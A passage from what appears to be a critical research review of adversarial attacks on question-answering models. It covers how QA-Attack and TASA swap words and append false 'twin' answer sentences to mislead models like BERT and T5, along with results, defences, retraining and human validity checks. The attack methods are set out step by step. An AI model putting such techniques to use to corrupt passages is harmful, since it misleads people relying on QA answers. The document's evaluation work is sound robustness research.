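In Li's yes/no example about the film *The Strangers*, some substitutes depart from the original meaning. Besides the two near-synonyms already described, the attack changes "expecting" a relaxing weekend to "spending" one, and break-ins in the director's "neighborhood" to break-ins in his "home". The sentences remain grammatical, but the last change alters a fact. QA-Attack's printed algorithm has no similarity threshold like TextFooler's, which might have blocked some of these words.

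### Results

Li and colleagues tested the attack on T5, LongT5 (a version of T5 for long texts) and BERT-base. The table gives the F1 scores they report before and after the attack, in per cent. A later section examines inconsistencies in these scores.

| Dataset | T5 | LongT5 | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.9 → 4.67 | 89.5 → 7.38 | 88.5 → 6.42 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 81.3 → 9.13 | 83.2 → 27.11 | 74.8 → 22.18 |
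| NewsQA | 66.8 → 3.61 | 67.2 → 15.32 | 60.1 → 14.91 |
| NarrativeQA | 67.5 → 5.61 | 68.9 → 4.62 | 62.1 → 3.86 |
| BoolQ | 85.2 → 8.64 | 86.1 → 17.67 | 80.4 → 18.39 |

T5 also fell below 9% on questions about medical records and financial reports.

These effects are large for so few edits. On SQuAD 1.1, the attack would have to make T5 fail on almost every question it originally answered correctly. If the attack really replaces only one word per passage, nearly every passage must contain a word whose replacement makes the model answer incorrectly, and the attack must find it within about ten attempts.

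The competing attacks did almost as well on the same test. T3, the best of them, reduced T5's score to 5.41%, less than one point behind QA-Attack, and TextFooler, the weakest, reduced it to 10.6%. T3 also reduced BERT-base's score to 8.79%, whereas the strongest version of T3 in Wang and colleagues' own paper, which could use the model's gradients, reduced BERT's score to 33.2%. The experiment may have been unusually favourable to every attack, in which case it gives little idea of how well any of them would work elsewhere.

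Some of the seven competitors are also odd choices. According to the bibliography in Li's thesis, the one labelled "RobustQA" comes from a 2018 paper on training models to tag parts of speech, not from the toolkit described above. Another comes from a project in which people wrote difficult questions by hand, and a third from a study of models that judge the relevance of search results. Li and colleagues mention standard or official settings for these, but do not explain how methods with such different purposes were used to edit passages.

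QA-Attack was the fastest method on every dataset. On SQuAD 1.1, it took an average of 10.6 seconds per question, compared with 12.4 for the next fastest method and 24.5 for the slowest. Its edited passages had a perplexity of 125, while those of its competitors ranged from 130 to 151. The paper gives no perplexity for the unedited passages, so it is hard to tell how much the edits reduced fluency.

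### What drives the effect

The attack was stronger when it had more substitutes to choose from for each word. On SQuAD 1.1, T5's F1 was 8.52% with one substitute per word, 4.67% with two and 2.17% with three. Most of the drop in F1 came with the first substitute. Adding more is almost guaranteed to strengthen the attack somewhat, because the longer list contains every option on the shorter one.

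The source of the substitutes mattered more on some datasets than on others. On SQuAD 1.1, T5 scored 5.31 with synonyms from WordNet and 4.67 with BERT's suggestions. On NarrativeQA, WordNet lowered the score further than BERT did, to 3.99 against 5.61. The one large difference was on BoolQ, where T5 scored 21.63 with WordNet and 8.64 with BERT. BERT's suggestions may have been better at deceiving the model, but the score would also be lower if they changed the correct answer more often, since one altered qualifier can turn a yes into a no.

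Li and colleagues also compared the combined ranking with each of its parts, selecting 3, 5, 7 or 10 words. The combination did best every time, and selecting more words improved every method. Giving attention more weight weakened the attack slightly, while giving deletion more weight weakened it much more, so attention seems to contribute more to the ranking. An attacker without a model similar to the victim might not see the same benefit.

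QA-Attack targeted different kinds of words than the attacks it was compared with. The table shows the percentage of attacked words in each word class. "Other" covers pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words.

| Dataset and attack | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, QA-Attack | 34 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 36 |
| SQuAD 1.1, TextFooler | 44 | 13 | 23 | 8 | 12 |
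| BoolQ, QA-Attack | 10 | 19 | 25 | 18 | 28 |
| BoolQ, TextFooler | 41 | 15 | 27 | 7 | 10 |

The high share of function words makes sense because the attack, unlike TextFooler, does not filter them out. Li and colleagues argue that changing function words disrupts a sentence's structure without noticeably changing its meaning. That is true of some function words, but swapping "before" for "after" or "he" for "she" can change who did something or when. The published examples do not help settle this, because all ten words changed in them are nouns, verbs or adjectives.

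Larger models were only slightly more robust to the attack. F1 after the attack was 5.67% for a BERT with two layers and 7.24% for one with 24. Even this small difference is hard to interpret without each model's score before the attack, since larger models usually start with higher scores.

### Transfer to other models

Li and colleagues tested transfer by running passages built against T5 on RoBERTa, DistilBERT and MultiQA, and passages built against RoBERTa on T5, DistilBERT and MultiQA. QA-Attack's passages lowered F1 more than those of TASA, TextFooler and T3 on both NarrativeQA and BoolQ. The version of the test in Li's thesis covers only the passages built against T5, and every score in it is below 25%.

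This is much stronger transfer than Jia and Liang found for AddAny, whose strings left other models scoring 51.0% on average. The models may share a weakness that word replacement exploits, or the edits may have changed the facts, in which case any model that reads the new passage correctly will give the new answer. Only checking whether the gold answer is still correct after the edits could show how much of the transfer comes from fooling the models.

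### Defences

Li and colleagues tested two defences on T5. Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions (FGWS) replaces rare words with more common synonyms, on the theory that attackers often swap a common word for a rare one. RanMASK hides random words during training so that the model learns not to rely too heavily on any one word. The table gives T5's exact match under QA-Attack, in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | FGWS | RanMASK |
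|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 5.68 | 21.03 | 30.26 |
| NarrativeQA | 7.23 | 38.33 | 34.47 |
| BoolQ | 13.90 | 38.34 | 40.51 |

Both defences helped, but neither came close to restoring normal performance. On BoolQ, T5 was less accurate than random guessing even with the better defence. FGWS may be poorly suited to QA-Attack because a masked language model tends to suggest common words, which FGWS would leave in place. The paper does not report how the defended models did on unedited passages, so it is unknown how much accuracy the defences sacrifice there.

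Models scored lowest under QA-Attack in five of the six comparisons with other attacks. The exception was NarrativeQA under FGWS, where T5 scored 37.21% against the attack based on handwritten questions.

### Retraining on edited passages

Li and colleagues ran QA-Attack on SQuAD 1.1's training set and added the edited passages to T5's training data. F1 on unedited passages rose slightly when attacked examples made up less than about 30% of the data, and fell when they made up more. It may have fallen because some edits change the correct answer. If the training label isn't updated to match, the model learns to give an answer that the passage no longer supports, and a larger share of such examples would do more harm.

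Retraining also made T5 more resistant to attack, and the benefit grew as the share of attacked examples rose from 0% to 40%. QA-Attack's examples helped more than those of the other methods. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the graph in Li's thesis shows an F1 of 55% or more with no attacked examples, far above the 4.67% in the main results.

Boreshban and colleagues had less success with edited questions. They expanded SQuAD's training set by 10% with examples from BERT-Attack and retrained BERT-large. Its F1 on unedited questions fell from 72.3% to 64.2%. BERT-Attack's successes dropped only from 794 to 746 out of 1,000. Two attacks not used in the retraining succeeded more often than before, with TextFooler's successes rising from 230 to 263 and DeepWordBug's from 484 to 566.

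## Attacks that rewrite the answer sentence and add a false copy

TASA (Twin Answer Sentences Attack) rewords the answer sentence so that it matches the question less closely, then adds a false copy that keeps the question's words. Cao and colleagues designed it after an experiment suggested that models find answers mainly by matching words from the question.

### Answering from the shared words

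The experiment used BERT and BiDAF models trained on SQuAD 1.1. Cao and colleagues looked at three groups of words that the answer sentence shares with the question: names, other content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) and function words. They removed either one group or everything except that group, and always kept the gold answer.

One question asks what city the Moscone Center is located in, and the passage mentions an event at the Moscone Center located in San Francisco. Keeping only the shared content words turns the answer sentence into "Was located San Francisco". The table gives each model's exact match on the original passages in per cent, followed by the change in percentage points.

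| Passage | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.91 | 65.72 |
| Answer sentence alone, without the rest of the passage | +2.79 | +3.27 |
| Shared names removed | −5.39 | −4.84 |
| Shared content words removed | −18.62 | −24.43 |
| Shared function words removed | −5.20 | −5.42 |
| Only shared names left | −23.42 | −26.75 |
| Only shared content words left | −5.27 | +0.86 |
| Only shared content words left, shuffled | +4.07 | +10.68 |
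| Only shared function words left | −24.08 | −22.24 |

Removing the shared content words hurt performance far more than removing the shared names, even though the names often determine what the question is about. BiDAF did slightly better with only the shared content words and the answer than with the full sentence.

The gain from shuffling is probably overstated, because the figures are the best results from several random orders. Cutting a sentence down also removes rival answers and moves the gold answer next to the question's words. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) lists that closeness as a separate shortcut. But sentences cut down to the shared names or function words are also short, and scores on them fell by more than 20 points, so the content words clearly matter.

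The result may reflect the questions as much as the models, since a person could probably also guess the answer from "Was located San Francisco". Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, ran similar tests on ten datasets. Their model kept an average of 89.2% of its original score when it saw only the content words of the passage, and 78.5% when the words in each sentence were shuffled. They concluded that most of the questions the model answered correctly did not require grammar or complex reasoning.

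Some later models show the same pattern. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, gave LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 science questions with the two facts needed to answer each. Shuffling the words within the facts barely changed accuracy, but removing the answer's keywords from the facts lowered it by 14 to 34 points.

### Building the two sentences

TASA first replaces pronouns with the names they refer to, so that "His" in a sentence about a patented motor becomes "Nikola Tesla's". It then finds the answer sentence by searching for the gold answer. Its keywords are the content words that this sentence shares with the question, in any grammatical form, excluding words in the answer.

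TASA ranks the keywords by importance score, as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. Computing the scores requires the victim model's probabilities, so TASA is a black-box attack only in the looser, soft-label sense.

Starting with the most important keyword, TASA tries synonyms in the same grammatical form. Cao and colleagues give the example of changing "Tesla investigated" to "Tesla looked into". For each edited passage C', the attack computes an effect score, the fall in the probability of the gold answer, g:

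E = P(g | q, C) − P(g | q, C')

TextFooler uses greedy search, keeping only the best version after each replacement. TASA uses beam search, keeping the five best versions and applying the next replacement to all of them. Suppose the model's probability for the gold answer starts at 90%. Replacing "originally" with "in the beginning" lowers it to 80%, while replacing it with "initially" lowers it only to 86%. Greedy search would drop the version with "initially". But replacing "wanted" with "required" might then lower the probability to 65% in the first version and 60% in the second. Beam search would find the 60% version because it kept both.

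TASA stops rewording when every version it has kept has an effect score of at least 0.2, when no keywords remain, or after five edits. It then discards versions that fail its quality rule or that a separate model classifies as unable to answer the question.

TASA makes the false copy from the original answer sentence, not the reworded one. It keeps the keywords and replaces the other names and nouns with random ones of the same type from the dataset, trying 20 for each. For example, "Tesla investigated" might become "Charlie investigated". It also replaces the content words of the gold answer to produce a planted answer. A second beam search picks the combination of reworded passage and false copy that most lowers the gold answer's probability, and the copy goes at the end of the passage.

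The false copy now shares more words with the question than the true answer sentence does. A model that relies on matching words should pick the false copy, while a careful reader should notice that it is about someone else. TASA returns the best passage it found even if the model still answers correctly.

### Tesla and the priesthood

In one published example, Tesla is ill with cholera, and his father promises to send him to the best engineering school if he recovers. The question is what Tesla's father originally wanted him to do. The table shows the part of the answer sentence that contains the answer.

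| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | his father had originally wanted him to enter the priesthood |
| Reworded | his dad had in the beginning required him to enter the priesthood |
| False copy | his father had originally wanted him to sadden the businessman |

BERT answered "sadden the businessman". It still gave the right answer after TextFooler and T3 had attacked the same passage.

The false copy begins with "The Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs's father", perhaps because the software labelled "Tesla" as an organisation. Random replacement often produces grammatical but absurd phrases like this. The copy also keeps "him", which a reader could take to mean Tesla.

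The algorithm should reword only the answer sentence, but the published examples also contain edits to other sentences. In this passage, the attack replaced "returned" with "delivered", so Tesla "delivered" to his birthplace. In an example about vaccination, it changed several words in other sentences and turned "This" into "Theersonify". The experiments may therefore have used a larger perturbation budget than the five edits per sentence that Cao and colleagues state.

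### Results on five datasets

Cao and colleagues tested the attack on BERT-base, BiDAF and SpanBERT-large, a larger BERT variant with training designed for spans. They used SQuAD 1.1, NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require more than one fact. The table gives exact match before and after the attack, in per cent. The post-attack score covers only the questions for which TASA produced a passage.

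| Dataset | Average passage (tokens) | BERT | SpanBERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 137 | 80.91 → 40.06 | 88.25 → 54.18 | 65.72 → 37.96 |
| Natural Questions | 153 | 67.39 → 43.23 | 71.74 → 51.08 | 56.77 → 37.86 |
| HotpotQA | 232 | 56.89 → 27.01 | 63.29 → 44.18 | 46.38 → 34.12 |
| NewsQA | 599 | 51.57 → 39.62 | 58.78 → 49.96 | 43.99 → 33.76 |
| TriviaQA | 784 | 58.61 → 51.50 | 67.51 → 63.86 | 45.19 → 40.21 |

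On SQuAD 1.1, TASA was much stronger than the attacks it was compared with. BERT scored 67.18% under TextFooler, 71.63% under T3 and 57.78% on ready-made AddSent passages. T3 ran without access to the model's gradients, although it had used them in its strongest results. TASA had little or no advantage on the two datasets with long passages. BERT's score on NewsQA was 39.54% under T3, almost the same as under TASA, and TextFooler was stronger than TASA against BiDAF on both datasets.

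TASA was also the fastest of the three automatic attacks on SQuAD 1.1 and ran the victim model fewer times per question than TextFooler did.

### Why long passages resist the attack

BERT lost 41 points on SQuAD 1.1 but only 7 on TriviaQA. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to passage length, because the edits can change only a small share of a long passage and the model has to spread its attention over more tokens. Length cannot be the only factor, because BERT lost more on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, which has shorter passages.

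TASA could not always make both kinds of edit. When it attacked BERT on SQuAD 1.1, 50.2% of the attacked passages had both, 8.9% had only a reworded sentence, and 40.9% had only a false copy, usually because the answer sentence shared no keyword with the question. The table gives BERT's exact match score for each group, in per cent.

| Dataset | All unedited passages | Both edits | Reworded sentence only | False copy only |
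|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 80.91 | 22.75 | 51.06 | 58.86 |
| Natural Questions | 67.39 | 33.09 | 47.55 | 60.80 |
| HotpotQA | 56.89 | 21.60 | 33.10 | 39.53 |
| NewsQA | 51.57 | 32.42 | 34.23 | 50.01 |
| TriviaQA | 58.61 | 48.07 | 51.86 | 60.01 |

The comparison is rough because each group contains different questions and the paper does not give the groups' scores before the attack. Still, the false copy alone seems to have had almost no effect on NewsQA and TriviaQA.

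One possible reason is that Cao and colleagues limited BERT's input to 384 tokens. They do not explain how they handled longer passages. If the software cut off the end, the false copy never reached BERT. If it split the passage into pieces, the copy was often in a different piece from the true answer sentence. However, the false copy alone had equally little effect on BiDAF on these datasets, even though BiDAF's limit was 800 tokens. A long passage may also state the answer more than once, and TASA rewords only one of those sentences.

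### What each part adds

Cao and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the attack at a time. The table gives BERT's exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1, in per cent, and a higher score means a weaker attack.

| Version of the attack | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 40.06 |
| No reworded sentence | 59.63 |
| No false copy | 54.13 |
| False copy keeps the gold answer | 57.63 |
| Keywords edited in random order | 41.44 |
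| Pronouns left in place | 39.95 |
| Synonyms from WordNet only | 43.19 |
| Synonyms from PPDB only | 45.08 |
| False copy changes names but not other nouns | 40.79 |
| False copy changes other nouns but not names | 43.95 |

The reworded answer sentence and the false copy each lower model performance considerably on their own, and they lower it further together. The reworded sentence appears to have a slightly larger effect than the false copy, although the versions of the attack cover different sets of questions.

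When the false copy kept the gold answer, the attack was about as weak as it was without a false copy. Exact match compares only the words of an answer, so a model that took "enter the priesthood" from a sentence about someone else's father would still be marked correct. The high score is therefore not evidence that the model ignored the false copy.

Ranking the keywords made little difference. Many answer sentences probably have no more than five keywords, so the attack can edit all of them in any order. A wider beam made the attack stronger, but the gains were small beyond five versions.

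### Where the new answers come from

If the false copy misleads the model, its new answers should resemble the planted ones. Cao and colleagues measured this with F1, using the planted answer in place of the gold answer. For BERT on SQuAD 1.1, this F1 score was 39.19%.

Some of this overlap would exist without the attack. TASA replaces only the content words of the gold answer, so the planted answer can keep a word such as "of", and a new date may share a year with the old one. BERT's answers on the unedited passages already overlapped by 15.08% with the planted answers, so the attack raised the overlap by about 24 points. The rise was 17 points for SpanBERT and 14 for BiDAF, but less than 7 for BERT on NewsQA, where the attack was weaker.

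Other wrong answers came from the original text rather than the added sentence. For the question of when Levi's Stadium opened, the gold answer is 2014. TASA added a sentence about a door that opened on 2 June 2013, but BERT answered "May 21, 2013", the date in the original passage on which the stadium was chosen to host the Super Bowl.

Newer language models can also represent sentences as similar because they share words, even when their meanings differ. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 compute for a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with most of the same words but a different meaning, much like TASA's false copy. At every depth of the networks, the original's vector was sometimes closer to that of the sentence with the different meaning than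 to that of the paraphrase.

Models trained specifically to compare meanings almost never made this mistake on a dataset where the edits mainly change names, as TASA's often do. They did much worse when the edit changed a colour, a size or the relation between two things. Rizwan and colleagues did not test question answering, so a model with this weakness might still answer questions correctly.

### Retraining on TASA's passages

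To see whether the attack could make models more robust, Cao and colleagues replaced part of SQuAD's training set with passages edited by TASA and trained BERT on several mixtures. With a suitable mixture, BERT did better under TASA and lost little on unedited passages. It also did better on AddSent's passages, which it had not seen in training.

The improvement on AddSent is weaker evidence than it seems, because both attacks put their false sentence at the end. A model could do well on both by learning to ignore the last sentence, as BiDAF did when Jia and Liang retrained it. Cao and colleagues do not report a test with the false copy in any other position.

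### Why TASA does not fit yes/no questions

TASA needs an answer that appears in the passage, both to find the answer sentence and to measure the model's confidence in a span. Yes/no questions, such as whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup, have no such span.

An attacker could adapt half of TASA to yes/no questions by choosing a relevant sentence in some other way, replacing its keywords and tracking the probability of "no". The false copy is harder to adapt because TASA makes it by replacing the answer with another of the same type, such as a different name or date. A sentence about another team winning the cup might lead the model to answer "yes", but TASA has no step for writing such a sentence.

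Li and colleagues call TASA incompatible with yes/no questions for this reason, although they include TASA in their transfer test on BoolQ, a yes/no dataset. They also ran it on NarrativeQA, where the gold answer often does not appear in the passage, but they do not explain how TASA found an answer sentence in those cases.

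## Whether the correct answer survives the edit

An attack score means little until someone has checked how many of the edited passages still support the gold answer. If a passage no longer supports it, a model that reads the passage correctly is marked wrong, as in the Normandy example.

The search for successful attacks raises the share of invalid edits, because it keeps edits that change the model's answer, and a good model changes its answer whenever the relevant facts change. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible edits change the correct answer, and that the model updates its answer correctly for all five. If a weak model also wrongly changes its answer for 19 of the other 95, the attack has 24 successes, of which 21% are invalid. If a strong model does so for only one, the attack has six successes, of which 83% are invalid. A raw count of successes is therefore less reliable for stronger models.

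The most direct check is to have people answer the questions from the edited passages. Inspecting a sample of edits by hand takes less work, and having another model judge the edits takes the least.

### Human readers under AddSent

Jia and Liang showed each passage and question to three crowdworkers, who copied their answers from the passage. They scored the majority answer, or a random one if all three differed. The table compares the crowdworkers' F1 score with the average F1 score of the sixteen models, both in per cent.

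| Passages | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| AddOneSent | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| AddSent | 79.5 | 36.4 |

The human score under AddSent overstates the damage, because AddSent counts the worst of up to five attempts. If people err on 7.4% of attempts, roughly their error rate on unedited passages, and the errors are independent, they get at least one of five attempts wrong 32% of the time (1 − 0.926⁵). That is more than their 20.5% error rate under AddSent, so repetition alone could explain the fall in their score. Real errors are not independent, since some questions are hard for everyone, but people lost only 3.4 points under AddOneSent, which allows a single attempt.

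Among questions that people answered correctly at first but wrongly under AddSent, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the models.

Jia and Liang also inspected 100 passages on which AddSent had made the BiDAF ensemble fail. They found seven minor grammatical errors and one contradiction, the "Islamic" for "Muslim" case already described. AddAny's search needs too many runs to use on people, so their only check on that attack was to inspect 100 of its failures, where they found no contradictions. One contradiction in a sample of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Crowdworkers had also already removed contradictory sentences from AddSent's output, so the AddSent result does not carry over to versions of the attack that skip this step.

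### Human verdicts on TASA

Cao and colleagues tested validity differently. They drew 150 sets of altered SQuAD 1.1 passages. Each set contained the versions of one original that TASA, TextFooler and T3 had made to attack BERT. Sixty-three non-expert annotators saw the gold answer and marked it as true, false or unanswerable for each version. They also ranked the three versions by quality, with 1 as the best.

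| Attack | Gold answer still right (%) | 95% confidence interval | Average quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASA | 79.1 | ±4.7 | 1.83 |
| TextFooler | 79.9 | ±4.5 | 1.52 |
| T3 | 85.9 | ±3.3 | 2.64 |

The T3 figure is surprisingly low. T3 leaves every original word in place and adds one sentence, often a garbled one, yet annotators rejected the gold answer for 14.1% of its passages. Some of these rejections are probably noise. In an example from the annotators' instructions, the question is "When did Luther and his wife live?" and the answer is "The Black Cloister", a former monastery. An annotator could reject that answer even if the passage were unedited. The paper gives no ratings of unedited passages, which would have shown how often this happens.

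### How much of TASA's effect is real

These figures set a lower limit on how often TASA deceived BERT. Exact match under the attack was 40.06%, so 59.9% of answers counted as errors. About 20.9% of the passages were invalid. In the worst case for the attack, every invalid passage produced an error, which leaves

59.9% − 20.9% = 39.0%

of passages that were valid and still led to an error. BERT's error rate before the attack was 19.1%. Invalid edits could therefore account for about half of the increase, but not all of it. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval for validity, 34.3% remains.

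The same sum is much less kind to the other two attacks.

| Attack on BERT | Errors (%) | Invalid passages (%) | Smallest possible share of valid passages with errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASA | 59.9 | 20.9 | 39.0 |
| TextFooler | 32.8 | 20.1 | 12.7 |
| T3 | 28.4 | 14.1 | 14.3 |

For TextFooler and T3, the last figure is below the 19.1% of errors that BERT made with no attack, so these numbers cannot show that either attack fooled it. They may well have fooled it, because BERT probably still returned the gold answer on some invalid passages, which makes the worst case unlikely. Finding out would require a separate validity rate for the passages on which BERT failed. The comparison with 19.1% is also approximate, because each attack produced passages for only some of the questions.

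### Models as judges

TASA uses a model to check its reworded sentences. For SQuAD 1.1, the model is a version of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 to recognise unanswerable questions. In a test, it recognised 81.8% of such questions.

The judges for the other four datasets seem far better, catching between 98.4% and 99.9%. But Cao and colleagues had to make their own unanswerable questions for these datasets by pairing passages with questions drawn at random. They point out that such questions are easy to spot because they may have nothing to do with the passage. It is much harder to notice that a synonym has removed the evidence for an answer.

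The judge also checks only that the passage contains an answer, without checking that it is still the gold answer, so it could approve a passage in which William I had replaced Richard I. Because the judge is itself a question-answering model, the edits that mislead the victim may mislead it too. The annotators rejected a fifth of TASA's passages even though the judge had already filtered them.

A large language model could be a better judge. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used people and GPT-4 to evaluate its word replacements, and both rated them well above those of earlier attacks. A model's ratings still need to be checked against human ones, especially when the model is similar to the one under attack.

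### Audits of word replacement

Much of the evidence from human ratings of word replacement comes from attacks on classifiers. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier genetic search averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

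Earlier surveys often asked people how similar two texts were. This wording matters because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between sentences at 0.98 and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three datasets that people judged. The share of short film reviews for which the attack changed BERT's label fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets. The word limit accounted for most of the drop, since removing it alone raised the rate on short reviews to 52.9%.

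Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict limits also reject edits that people would accept. In question answering, an edit can also change the meaning of a passage without changing the correct answer, for example when it alters what the passage says about one event and the question is about another.

Later audits also found many bad substitutions, though the rates vary with the task and the question put to people:

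- *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four common ways of choosing substitutes and found that a large share of the words were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Attacks that use WordNet, for instance, ignore which sense of a word the sentence calls for.
- *Double Perturbation* (2021) had people label the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym replacement, using 100 successful attacks. The label stayed the same for 85% of the original texts, but for only 71% of the nearby variants that the method had built to expose the model's weakness.
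- *PromptRobust* (2023) had five volunteers compare 100 altered prompts for language models with the originals, and they accepted at least 85%. The study left out attacks that add text at the end, because these do not alter the original prompt. That reasoning would not be safe for context passages, where an added sentence can contradict the answer.

### The dispute over human evaluation

Li and colleagues report no human study of QA-Attack. They write that imperceptibility to humans is a focus of attacks on other tasks, such as summarisation, but not of theirs, because the applications differ. They add that earlier work has evaluated attacks without human judges.

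The first reason is somewhat persuasive. A person who asks a chatbot a question may never see the passage behind the answer, so an attacker has little need to hide an odd word. People often notice such words when they see them. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) showed 378 participants more than 3,000 original and altered texts, and they recognised 60.3% of the altered ones as the work of a computer.

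But whether people notice an edit is a separate question from whether it changes the correct answer. A reader can spot "sappy motorbike" and still know what the critic thought, while a fluent edit to a date may go unnoticed and make the gold answer wrong. Even an attacker who doesn't care about detection needs passages for which the gold answer is still correct to show that a model reads badly. Li and colleagues' appeal to earlier work is even weaker, because one of the three papers they cite, by Madry and colleagues, is about image classifiers, where this problem doesn't arise.

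They note that changing "always" to "sometimes" in yes/no questions can invert the correct answer without much effect on fluency or detectability. If so, the perplexity and grammar scores they report would not reveal the problem, which is a good reason to check whether the correct answer survives the edit.

Invalid edits alone are unlikely to explain QA-Attack's whole effect. On BoolQ, T5's error rate rose from about 15% to 86%, so about 71% of the passages would have to be invalid to explain the whole increase. The true share is unknown. TASA's rate of 20.9% is a poor estimate of it, because TASA takes its substitutes from synonym lists and filters the results, whereas QA-Attack accepts whatever words BERT predicts.

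### Contrast sets

Other tests change the correct answer on purpose, so that a model that keeps its old answer fails. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial examples as almost the "methodological opposite" of this approach. To build a contrast set, experts on a dataset make small edits to a test item, usually ones that change the correct answer, and record the new answer. They write the edits without consulting a model, to avoid targeting one model's quirks.

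Readers of ROPES, one of the datasets, must apply a background passage to a new situation. In one edited example, hormones that cause a plant to grow become hormones that cause it to stop growing.

Gardner and colleagues report the usual scores and also consistency, which is the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. If each set has one original and one edited version with a different answer, a model that ignores the edits can still get half the items right, but its consistency is zero. The table shows the results for four reading datasets, each tested with a model that was at or near the best at the time. Scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ, all as percentages.

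| Dataset | Text edited | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Question or passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Question or passage | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Question or passage | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Question | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

Some of the edited items may be harder than the originals. To test this, members of the team answered items they had not written themselves. Their scores fell from 95.2% on the original items to 88.4% on the edited ones for Quoref, and from 76.0% to 73.0% for ROPES. Difficulty could therefore explain nearly half of the model's drop on Quoref and a fifth of its drop on ROPES.

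Edits that weren't made to test models reduce model performance much less. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, real revisions of Wikipedia passages lowered the F1 of BERT-style models by at most 3.06%.

For most datasets, experts took one to three minutes per item to write a contrast set by hand. A good score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a bad score, because the experts cannot cover every small edit that would change the answer.

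### Entity substitution

A program can make such edits when the answer is a name, date or number. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced every mention of the gold answer a in the passage with another answer a' and made a' the new gold answer:

(q, a, C) → (q, a', C')

In their example, the question is who the US fought in World War I, and the edited passage says the US declared war on Taiwan. The model should answer "Taiwan", but it answers "Germany".

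These edits also need a validity check, since the rest of the passage may no longer fit the new name. When people marked the answer in 80 to 100 edited passages, they chose the substitute 82% of the time. They chose the gold answer in unedited passages 91% of the time, so about half of the apparent failures would have occurred without any edit. The TASA study did not include this comparison with unedited passages.

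Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. They tested T5 models trained on Natural Questions or on NewsQA. The first rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and the second gave it much less often. The old answer came back in up to 20% of cases for the first model and up to 75% for the second. To summarise this, they define a memorisation ratio:

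M = p(old) / (p(old) + p(new))

where p(old) and p(new) are the shares of questions on which the model gives the old and the new answer. If a model gives the old answer to 20 of 100 questions, the new answer to 50 and something else to 30, M is 20/70, or 29%. The 30 other answers do not affect the ratio, so a low M does not prove that the model reads the passage well.

For the model trained on Natural Questions, M was 27.1% on development questions whose answers also appeared in the training data, but only 1.5% on the rest. This suggests that the model was recalling answers from training, as large language models also do. For span-picking models, M was near zero because the edited passage no longer contained the old answer. At least 15% of the time, these models still gave an answer that was neither the old one nor the new one.

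Training on several passages at once also helped. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained that way.

One version of the test preserves the answer, like an ordinary attack. It replaces a name with an alias, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", and counts either name as correct. T5 still gave a different answer at least 15% of the time, although some of these answers were other forms of the original name that exact-match scoring marked as wrong.

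Longpre and colleagues then added edited passages to the training data, increasing its size by a quarter. M fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on questions with familiar answers. Exact match rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions.

Following the passage is not always desirable. When the program replaced a number or date with a name, which makes the passage absurd, the model kept the old answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. This counts as a failure in the test, but Longpre and colleagues note that it may give some accidental protection against planted misinformation. Training a model to follow the passage would presumably weaken that protection.

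## How attack success is calculated and compared

An attack can look 25%, 37.5% or 45% effective in the same experiment, depending on what the researchers count. These figures come from the hypothetical example described earlier, in which a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and an attacker then makes a valid edit to every passage.

| Before the attack | After the attack | Questions |
|---|---|---|
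| Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 10 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 5 |

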